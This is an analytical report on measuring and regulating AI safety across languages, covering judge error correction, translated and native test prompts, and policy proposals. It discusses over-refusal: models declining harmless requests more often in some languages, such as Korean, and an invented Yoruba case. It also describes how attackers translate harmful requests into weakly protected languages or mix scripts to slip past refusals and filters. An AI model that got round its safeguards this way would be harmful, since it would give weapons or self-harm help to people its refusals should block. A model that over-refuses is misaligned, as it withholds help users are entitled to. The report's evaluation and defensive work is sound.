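Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own products. The gap of almost five points between the rows comes from the instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website, Claude.ai. A floor would therefore have to specify which version it applies to, and a company that uses the API can't rely on the Claude.ai score. Neither score includes the further safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but gave details on how to do it more safely.

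How low the worst-served language could score, given these pooled scores, depends on its share of the prompts. If each language supplied a seventh, the Claude.ai score would mean that no language scored below 96.7%, even if the other six had perfect scores. The API score guarantees much less, since it is compatible with 97% in six languages and about 81% in the seventh. If one language supplied only 2% of the prompts, even the Claude.ai score would allow a failure rate of 23.5% in that language.

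The over-refusal rate of 0% is easier to interpret, because if the model refused none of the harmless requests, it refused none in any of the seven languages, whatever each language's share of the requests.

The card pools the results for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the earlier Fable 5 in the same way. All three did slightly better than Fable 5.1 on harmful requests through the API, scoring between 96.34% and 96.94%. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The card doesn't show whether the gap was concentrated in a particular language, such as Hindi.

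Aziz and colleagues class four of the seven languages (English, French, Mandarin and Russian) as high-resource and the other three (Arabic, Hindi and Korean) as mid-resource. In the small open models, refusals fell by nine points from the high-resource group to the middle one and by a further 35 in the low-resource group, so a test in these seven languages would have missed most of the decline. A Yoruba speaker can look up how Claude's knowledge score in Yoruba compares with its score in English, but not how reliably Claude refuses harmful requests in Yoruba.

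## Making safety scores comparable between languages

Suppose a developer publishes a harmful compliance rate for each language, and it is 8% in both Thai and Swahili. The two rates may not be comparable. A bad translation may have made some of the Swahili requests harmless, or the requests may describe a crime that doesn't exist where Swahili speakers live. The model may have misunderstood the requests, and the judge may have missed more of the unsafe answers in Swahili than in Thai. A floor should correct for bad prompts and bad judging, but it should not be more lenient for a language because models are less safe in it.

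### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Many tests translate a single set of prompts so that every language gets the same requests, but some of the translations are poor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail, a published set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine languages. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, 945 prompts in all. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about drinking it, which a model has no safety reason to refuse.

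Even a faithful translation, such as a request in Bengali for an American's Social Security number, can seem out of place. *All Languages Matter* (2023) describes XSafety, another translated test set. Professional translators proofread it twice, but the paper warns that the sentences may not represent harm in the other cultures.

Adapted prompts replace foreign details with local ones. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, asked translators to keep the intent and tone of a harmful request instead of translating word for word. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, measured how much such changes matter. They prepared 670 requests about security and crime in four versions each, combining English or Korean with American or Korean places and institutions. Another 565 requests had no local details, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. They scored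 the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100 for harmful content, giving more weight to more dangerous details.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. This made Korean look safer, but the requests were jailbreaks that experts had refined against mostly American models. When the researchers asked for the same things directly, the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but five open models complied 6 points more often. A language can look safe merely because translated jailbreaks work less well in it, and an attacker who writes in Korean could refine a more effective one.

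Some of the apparent safety was excessive caution, since models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean. By contrast, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that translated prompts drew unsafe answers from the open models Olmo, Gemma and Apertus 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals.

Native prompts start from local harms, including some that translated English prompts would miss. For example, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a scam based on *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay. The test has 450 jailbreaks for each of ten countries, in the country's main language, based on requests that native speakers selected. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 33.8% of the prompts for Türkiye, 40.4% for the US and 63.8% for the United Arab Emirates.

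Those rates don't show that GPT-5.4 is less safe in Arabic than in Turkish, because the two languages were tested with different requests. The attacks may also differ in strength, since the researchers kept those that had worked against three other models. Rules can also differ between places that share a language. *BabelSafe* (2026), which takes its definitions of harm from 17 regional regulatory sources, treats French and Canadian French as separate settings.

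To compare languages, testers need the same prompts translated into each one, with native speakers checking every translation. Prompts originally written in each language are a better test of local dangers. Testers need to score the two sets separately, because in a combined score, good results on translated prompts could hide a failure to recognise a local scam.

### Answers that are safe by accident

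Small models often seem safer in languages they barely understand, as the Somali test showed. Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety". Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, because an answer can't be in both categories. But of the seven models with unsafe rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals. The French model CroissantLLM gave unsafe answers only 8% of the time, but scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge test.

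*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* links harm to comprehension more directly. When its four small models understood a request in a lower-resource language, they gave harmful answers 71.0% of the time, close to the 67.9% for the same requests in English. When they didn't understand it, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. These figures exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers tested comprehension separately from the answers, so this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the models being safer only where they were confused.

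Harmless requests provide a simple check. In *TukaBench* (Azime et al., 2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, models gave more off-target answers to harmless prompts in those languages than in English. Rates varied even between languages with similarly little data, and on harmful prompts, off-target answers were much more common in Igbo than in Chichewa. *TukaBench* uses a separate label for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language.

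The way testers count unclear answers can greatly change a model's safety score. If they drop Llama 3.1 8B's unclear answers in Somali, for example, its harmful compliance rate rises from 12% to 63%. The 12% is the better estimate of how often people get harmful help now, while the 63% suggests how often they might get it if the model's Somali improved but its refusals did not change. Testers should publish the counts of harmful, refused and unclear answers so that readers can calculate both rates.

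### Judges of unequal quality

An LLM judge can be reliable in one language and poor in another. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares the judge Qwen Guard with human labels on 50 prompts per language. The two agreed every time in Korean but only 70% of the time in Swahili. The labellers read Korean translations of the answers, so some of the disagreement may come from the translation.

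The gap is avoidable. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports strong agreement between its judge and native speakers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.84). By contrast, *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, caught only about 22% of unsafe answers in Arabic. If such a judge raised no false alarms, a model that was unsafe 20% of the time would appear unsafe only 4.4% of the time.

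Published checks of LLM judges often don't reveal these differences. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how researchers validate their judges, and several of the studies it covers report a single figure for all languages combined. One study relied on GPT-4's earlier results in English.

Judge models can also refuse or fail to give a verdict. In the Korean study, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but returned verdicts on only 77.4% of the material. Azime and colleagues found that up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. Testers who drop these cases may lose the most dangerous answers, so people should grade these cases instead.

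Combining several judges doesn't guarantee equal quality across languages either. Lee, Maurya and colleagues tried every panel of three from 24 judge configurations. The best panel for the original English prompts had an F-score of 0.882, which fell to 0.754 on Korean prompts with Korean settings. They chose a different panel that was less accurate in English but worked reasonably well on all four versions of the prompts.

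### Correcting for judge error

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true unsafe rate. Let $u$ be that rate, $d$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge detects and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. The judge will then mark a share $p$ of all answers unsafe:

$$p = ud + (1-u)f$$

Solving for $u$ gives

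$$u = \frac{p-f}{d-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In this invented example, the uncorrected scores are the same in two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge marks unsafe | 8% | 8% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
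| Unsafe answers detected | 95% | 70% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Limit of 8% | passes | fails |

The raw score is too high in language A, where the judge's false alarms outnumber the unsafe answers it misses, and too low in language B, where the reverse is true. False alarms matter most when limits are strict. If only 1% of a model's answers were unsafe, the judge in language A would still mark 2.9% of them unsafe.

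To find $d$ and $f$, people have to label some of the answers that the judge has graded. An overall agreement rate or a kappa is not enough, because the correction needs the two error rates separately. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-u)^2 f(1-f)}{m_s} + \frac{u^2 d(1-d)}{m_u}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge grades, and $m_s$ and $m_u$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers among those that people label.

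If the judge grades a very large number of answers, the first term is close to zero. Estimating the true rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, then takes human labels on about 950 randomly chosen answers in language A and about 3,000 in language B. If the floor requires the whole range to be below 8%, language A would pass with a range of 5.5% to 7.5%, but language B would not, because its range would be 7.8% to 9.8%.

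Without the judge, people would have to label about 2,300 answers in language A and 3,100 in language B to reach the same precision. The judge saves more than half of the human work in language A but almost none in language B. With only 700 prompts, the margin of error would still be two to three points even if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

Because most answers are safe, a small random sample is a poor way to measure how many unsafe answers a judge detects. If 8% of answers are unsafe, a sample of 50 will contain only about four unsafe ones, too few to distinguish a judge that detects 95% of them from one that detects 70%. Testers can add more unsafe answers to the human-labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of unsafe answers differs between the sample and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

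That condition can easily fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when testers measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and apply the result to another's. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, its $d-f$ was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The smaller $d-f$ is, the more the division magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Sharing the correction between models could even make the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence.

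Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to languages. If testers applied language A's 95% detection rate to language B, they would calculate 6.5% instead of 8.8% and wrongly pass the model. Testers therefore need human labels from each language and, unless the judge proves equally good on different models, from each model too.

### A statistical model of unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues try to separate the reasons for unsafe answers. They tested 16 commercial chatbots from five families, all now dated, using up to four settings for how random each chatbot's answers are, which made 61 configurations in total. They gave each configuration the MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese), which produced about 1.9 million responses. They used GPT-5.2 to judge the responses.

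Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the probability that chatbot $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \alpha_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i + \delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL})$$

The chatbot's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language. The prompt's difficulty in English, meaning how hard it is to answer safely, is $\beta_i$. The language adds difficulty $\gamma_L$ to every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in that language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there.

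For example, let $\alpha = 2$, $\theta = 1$ and $\beta = -0.5$. Then $x$ is 3 in English, and the chance of a safe answer is 95%. If Swahili has a general difficulty of 0.2, the chance falls to 93%. If this prompt also has a gap of 0.8 in Swahili, perhaps because of a bad translation, the chance falls to 73%.

Giving each chatbot a single safety level assumes that chatbots that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse other kinds too. The MultiJail results strongly support this assumption. The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, where the results only just met their criterion.

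The equation alone can't separate a language's difficulty from the gaps of individual prompts, because raising $\gamma$ by one and lowering every $\tau$ in that language by one leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts, those whose difficulty changed least between English and the other languages, and required their gaps to be close to zero. If the anchors become harder in Swahili, the method attributes the change to the language. It also pulls the other prompts' gaps towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

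Repeated sampling addresses a different problem, which is that a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, so a single run can be misleading. The researchers simulated answers that depended on one underlying trait. The main pattern explained 24% of the variation with one run per prompt and 73% with ten. In the real data, answers varied most between runs in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable there.

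### When English is the least safe language

The table gives the range of failure rates across each family's configurations, averaged over the ten languages:

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

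English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, most of them Grok. Grok configurations gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For those that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Several of the 22 configurations are the same chatbot with different settings, so the 22 are not independent cases. With one configuration per chatbot, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 chatbots.

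The result partly depends on the prompts. On XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. On Choi and colleagues' native prompts, another version of Grok, Grok 4.20, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the American prompts and to between 21.1% and 48.2% of those for the other nine countries. An English score is therefore not a reliable best or worst case for other languages.

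Failure to understand the language explains little of the difference in Grok's unsafe rates. GPT-4.1 mini classified 2.2% of the audited answers as such failures, with the highest share, 4.0%, in Javanese. Removing these answers raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate. Zhang and colleagues audited only Grok this way, because they saw no signs of incomprehension in other model families. The audit leniently counted any answer that engaged with the content as genuine, so it could miss a fluent answer to a question that Grok had misread. The result can't be extended to small open models, which fail to understand far more often.

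### Limits of the evidence

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. But a few bad translations had a large effect. The hot-wiring prompt accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps, including the largest, which was in Swahili. In Bengali, chatbots answered it safely only 42.9% of the time.

The 1% figure comes from automatic measures of translation quality, which agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, especially in Chinese. Noisy measurements make any relationship look weaker than it is. The native speakers' ratings showed almost no relationship overall, but they covered only three of the nine translated languages, with one rater per language. Nobody checked the translations in Swahili or Javanese, where prompt-specific gaps were most common.

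Culture may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and unusually large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. The English prompts had problems too, as GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A chatbot that refuses such a question gets credit for safety even though it is over-refusing.

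To check GPT-5.2's judgments, two of the researchers graded 30 answers per language, with help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and from Google Translate in the other languages. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of answers, but 30 answers are far too few to estimate a detection rate for each language. The choice of judge could also decide whether a chatbot passes a limit of, say, 8% unsafe answers. One GPT-4o mini configuration had an unsafe rate of 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

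If most prompts really are harder in one language, the method may also choose anchors that share this problem and treat them as its neutral standard. In simulations where half of the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture of gaps like the one estimated from the real data, the share was 27%.

### Raw or adjusted scores

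A floor should use the unsafe rate in each language, after testers have replaced faulty prompts and corrected for judge error. It should not use $\theta$, which leaves out the effects of language. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help 3% of the time in English and 12% in Swahili, and every other chatbot also does much worse in Swahili. The equation could attribute most of the difference to the language's difficulty, and $\theta$ would look normal even though the chatbot gives harmful help four times as often in Swahili.

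The data alone also can't show whether Swahili is hard or all the chatbots are less safe in it, because adding the same amount to a language's difficulty and to every chatbot's $\delta$ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged. A developer could therefore dispute a failed test by arguing for different statistical assumptions.

The equation also can't replace testing in a new language. When Zhang and colleagues withheld all the data for one language, the equation still ranked a randomly chosen safe answer above an unsafe one about 87.5% of the time. This ranking is good evidence about which chatbots and prompts are riskier, but it doesn't establish whether the unsafe rate is 4% or 12%.

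The adjusted values are more useful for finding out why a language failed. If one prompt has a large gap, a native speaker should check its translation first. Testers can correct a faulty translation and run the prompt again. If they have to drop the prompt, they should drop it in every language so that the sets still match. If a chatbot has a strongly negative $\delta$ in Swahili across many well-translated prompts, the developer needs to improve the chatbot.

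## Writing a safety floor that holds in every language

Once testers have comparable unsafe rates for each language, someone has to decide how high those rates may be and which languages the limit covers. Both decisions depend on whom the limit is meant to protect. Ordinary users need protection in the language they speak, but everyone also needs protection from people who misuse a model and can pick whichever language works best for them. The New Delhi commitments of 2026, the EU's code for general-purpose models and the AILuminate benchmark all lack a numerical limit that every language must meet.

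### Equal protection and misuse

Suppose a teenager in Mombasa asks a chatbot in Swahili about ways to hurt herself. The chatbot should take her distress seriously, give no methods and point her to help she can reach. If it does this in English but describes a method in Swahili, she has less protection than an English speaker and no way of knowing it. A safety floor should therefore require equal protection in every language.

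Someone who wants help with a weapon can run his request through a translation program, send it in Yoruba and translate the answer back, without speaking Yoruba. If the model refuses him in English but not in Yoruba, the English refusal delays him by only a few minutes. Protection against misuse is therefore only as strong as it is in the least protected language in which the model is still useful.

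If $h_\ell$ is the harmful compliance rate in language $\ell$, the two requirements are

$$h_\ell \le t \;\text{ for every } \ell \in S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\ell \in U} h_\ell \le t_m$$

Both are performance floors, but they cover different lists of languages. $S$ contains the languages the service supports, while $U$ contains every language, script or mixture in which the model gives useful answers, whether or not the developer supports it. The limit on misuse, $t_m$, can also be stricter than $t$.

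Failures also differ in whom they endanger. A chatbot that handles self-harm badly in Swahili endangers the people who use it in Swahili, while help with a weapon in that language endangers people who have never used the chatbot at all.

### An example with four languages

In this invented example, harmful requests are spread across languages in the same proportions as all other traffic:

| Language | Share of traffic | Harmful compliance rate |
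|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 1% |
| Hindi | 20% | 2% |
| Swahili | 8% | 4% |
| Yoruba | 2% | 12% |

The average rate is $0.70 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 2 + 0.08 \times 4 + 0.02 \times 12 = 1.66\%$, so the chatbot meets a 2% limit on the average. It fails if the limit is 5% in each language, because its rate in Yoruba is 12%.

An attacker who knows about the weakness faces the 12% rate, about seven times the average. If other attackers follow and Yoruba's share of harmful requests rises from 2% to 20%, the average more than doubles to 3.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Attackers can therefore change the result of an average rule, but not of a floor, by switching languages.

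Even 12% understates the danger, because an attacker can try again. If he sent ten differently worded versions of a request in Yoruba and the results were independent, he would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.88^{10}$). A model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the next, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still above 12%.

### Limits on both kinds of error

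Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot and cuts the harmful compliance rate in Yoruba from 12% to 3%, but over-refusal in Yoruba rises to 35%. The chatbot now meets a floor that limits only harmful compliance, because its highest rate is 4%, in Swahili. But a Yoruba speaker who asks how to store insecticide away from children has about a one in three chance of being refused.

A limit on average over-refusal would also miss this. If the chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests in each of the other three languages, the average is only 2.7%. Both limits have to apply in each language. With a 10% limit on over-refusal, the retrained chatbot fails in Yoruba.

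A developer can lower either rate by making the model more or less cautious, but doing so raises the other. Meeting both limits may require a model that better distinguishes harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, which is harder and more expensive.

When grading responses to self-harm requests, graders should count an answer as acceptable only if it is both safe and supportive. Counting refusals is not enough, because a flat refusal withholds a method from the teenager in Mombasa without offering her any help.

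### Which rule suits which property

| Property | Rule | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to ordinary users | Limit on harmful compliance in each language | Every supported language |
| Help with harmless requests | Limit on over-refusal in each language | Every supported language |
| Resistance to serious misuse | Stricter limit on the worst language | Every language in which the model is useful |
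| Total number of harmful answers | Average | All traffic |
| Choice between chatbots that pass | Minimax or average | Depends on the buyer |

The average belongs in the table because total harm matters too. If the rate of harmful answers in English rose from 1% to 2%, the increase would add more harmful answers than Yoruba produces in total, but English would still be within the 5% limit.

A parity rule suits none of these properties well, because the developer could satisfy it by levelling down, letting the rates in English, Hindi and Swahili rise to 12%. A wide gap between languages is still a useful warning that safety training has not carried over.

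### Are weak languages harmless?

One argument for leaving a language out of the safety floor when a model performs poorly in it is that the model's answers there are of little use to an attacker. The small open models that Dahir tested in Somali did mostly reply with nonsense or refusals.

The argument doesn't work for stronger models. In Anthropic's table of knowledge scores, Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5.5 and 93.6% for Sonnet 5.5. Even Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four, reaches 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba, 94.0% in Swahili and 96.6% in Hindi.

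These percentages slightly overstate the models' performance because the test has four options per question, so guessing alone scores 25%. If Haiku scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would be 82% of the way from guessing to its English level, still far above what it would score if it didn't understand Yoruba.

A model's weaker refusals in Yoruba would matter less if its harmful answers were also less useful. A rough measure of danger is the harmful compliance rate multiplied by $q$, the usefulness of a harmful answer compared with one in English. In the four-language example, Yoruba would be as safe as English only if $q$ were one-twelfth, because $12\% \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 1\%$. To meet the 5% limit on this measure, $q$ would have to be no more than about 0.4. The knowledge scores don't suggest a loss of usefulness anywhere near that large.

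Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than writing long, accurate instructions, so a model's Yoruba answers may be worse than its score implies. But an attacker who writes in Yoruba doesn't need good Yoruba back if the model can answer in another language. Anthropic's documentation explains how to set the language of the answers separately from that of the questions, so testers should also make requests in one language and ask for answers in another.

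This means that the developer has to rely on refusals and filters in Yoruba, as it does in English, but it is not evidence that Claude complies with harmful requests in Yoruba. For a small model, poor comprehension may give some protection for now, but a developer who claims an exemption on that basis should have to repeat the comprehension test with every new version.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

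An industry proposal for deciding which languages to cover appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July. The Forum is a body set up by leading AI developers, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for these severe risks are mostly in English. Since nobody can test every language in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers:

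| Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|
| High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous actors, language family, script and available resources | Full capability |
| Additional languages | Basic capability |
| Low-resource languages | A "minimum safety floor" and targeted research |

The Forum doesn't give this floor a number, a test or a consequence, so it isn't yet a pass-or-fail rule. By themselves, the tiers would assign the least testing to the languages in which small open models refuse least reliably. The Forum recommends broader coverage than the tiers provide for jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, because attackers can exploit any language, including one with few ordinary users. This is the same distinction as between the lists $S$ and $U$.

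A safety floor also needs more than a list of languages. The Forum describes attacks that mix languages within a prompt, or write one language in another's script so that filters miss it. It recommends that native speakers carry out the attacks and vary the language, cultural setting and user's apparent fluency or expertise at the same time. A model might respond safely to a fluent speaker's plain request but fail when the same request is in broken Hindi full of chemical terms.

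For weapons and cyber attacks, the Forum wants testers to measure uplift, meaning how much further someone gets with the model than without it. This requires a baseline for each language, such as what the same person could find by searching the web in Yoruba. The Forum lists building these baselines as future work. The right baseline also depends on the attacker. Someone who reads only Yoruba may gain a lot from information that is easy to find in English, while someone who uses Yoruba only to get past refusals can already search the web in English.

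Finally, the Forum recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed. It advises against reducing the results to one overall score. If a developer followed this advice, outsiders could check whether it meets a floor, which they can't do from results pooled across seven languages.

### The New Delhi commitments

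*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. One of the two commitments is to strengthen testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

According to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise", with "flexibility" in their tools and methods. The commitment mainly aims to make AI work well for more people, though better tests could also cover whether models refuse harmful requests. It is voluntary, and these accounts mention no list of languages, pass mark or penalty. A signatory could test its chatbot in Yoruba,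 find that it complies with 12% of harmful requests, and still meet the commitment.

In *The Big Picture* (2026), consultants at The Asia Group expect companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme for AI developers. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, warn that the commitment could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They call for independent tests and for companies to publish detailed results of their own tests. They also want tests to match how a system is actually used. Testers of a service that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog, for example, should ask about reproductive health as people in the Philippines encounter it, because a general test of Tagalog would reveal much less.

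### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's code offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each developer that signs to define measurable levels of risk and explain which are acceptable. The developer must add a safety margin and may release the model only if the risk is still acceptable. If it is not, the developer must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include holding back, restricting or recalling the model. This is a much firmer consequence than anything in the New Delhi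 commitments, although developers choose their own thresholds.

The chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but it doesn't name any language. Developers must also test at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model. Anyone can use a translation program, so a developer who attacks a model only in English has arguably not met that standard. Signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks, which supports this reading. The safety margin must also allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, so a developer who doesn't test some languages ought to leave a wider margin.

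This argument covers misuse much better than equal protection. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. Public mental health is only one of the examples they must consider when looking for further risks. A developer could follow the chapter closely without testing how its chatbot answers questions about self-harm in Swahili.

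The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) requires developers to publicly describe the languages in their training data, with a focus on the EU's official ones. However, the Code of Practice doesn't require an equivalent list of the languages used in safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to demand information or recall models were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission could use these powers to ask for safety test results by language.

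### MLCommons AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. It grades chatbots in English and French, and MLCommons describes its Chinese tests as limited. Work on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese is under way, but MLCommons does not list Swahili or Yoruba.

The grades in version 1.0 are relative. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that they compare a chatbot's number of rule-breaking answers with those of reference models, chosen to represent the best open models of up to 15 billion parameters. If the reference models gave harmful answers 15% of the time in a low-resource language such as Yoruba, a chatbot with a rate of 12% would look good by comparison. A floor needs a fixed limit that doesn't loosen in languages where every model is weak.

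A separate jailbreak benchmark, still in draft, measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. Suppose one chatbot's harmful compliance rate rises from 1% to 6% under attack and another's rises from 12% to 15%. The second has the smaller fall in safety but is far less safe. A floor should therefore limit the rate under attack rather than the size of the increase. It also needs a limit for ordinary requests, since a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

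MLCommons is also building a test of text and images with partners in Asia (MLCommons, *The Performance and Representation Gap*, 2026). By March 2026, the test had more than 7,000 prompts from four places. In one prompt, a user asks whether a clock would be a good retirement gift for a Chinese colleague. A good answer includes a warning, because "giving a clock" sounds like a Chinese phrase about attending a funeral. The regional partners decide which answers are acceptable in their own cultures.

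Local definitions suit equal protection, since people who live in a place know which answers would hurt or mislead users there. They are riskier for serious misuse, because if one country's partners had a looser definition of dangerous chemical advice, an attacker anywhere could write in that country's language to get around stricter definitions elsewhere. For weapons, developers need a common minimum definition, which local experts can make stricter but not looser. Some places may need a stricter definition because, according to the Forum, an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere may really help an attacker in a country with few controls on biological materials.

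### Languages the developer does not support

A developer could try to meet the safety floor by removing Yoruba from the list of supported languages. For ordinary users, that is honest only if the chatbot tells people who write in Yoruba that it can't help them reliably. It should still give a crisis contact to someone who mentions suicide. A limit on over-refusal makes little sense in a language where the service is supposed to decline, but the limit on serious misuse still applies, because attackers have no reason to avoid unsupported languages.

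The gap between supported and usable languages can be wide. Anthropic's table covers English and 14 other languages, but its documentation describes Claude as capable in many more. Anthropic also advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results. Testers shouldn't follow that advice, because many people write Hindi in the Latin alphabet and an attacker may do so on purpose.

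To decide which languages belong in $U$, testers could use a short comprehension test and include every language in which the model scores at least halfway between guessing and its English score. If 400 languages qualify, searching for the weakest one is better than testing a random sample. For example, testers could screen all 400 with machine translation, then have native speakers test the languages with the worst results. An attacker needs only one language in which the model fails, and a random sample could miss it. Even if the model passed in 59 randomly chosen languages, testers could be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than 20 of the 400.

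### Severity of harm

A single harmful compliance rate gives a recipe for a nerve agent the same weight as a tip for cheating in an exam. Suppose a test has 950 requests about minor harms and 50 about weapons. A chatbot that helps with 3% of the minor requests and 24% of the weapons requests has an overall rate of 4.1%, which passes a limit of 5%.

Each type of harm therefore needs its own limit. A buyer might accept a 5% failure rate for advice about illegal drugs, where many failures are borderline, but almost no failures for weapons.

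Very low limits on failure rates are hard to verify. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests in each language without a single failure. Even that rate might be too high when an attacker can send thousands of requests. For the most serious harms, testers can instead give skilled attackers a fixed amount of time in each language and require that none of them gets substantial help. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, though it doesn't produce a precise rate.

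### Testing the model and its filters separately

A finished chatbot usually combines a model trained to refuse with filters that check requests and answers. The Forum notes that researchers still don't know whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both, and it recommends testing each separately.

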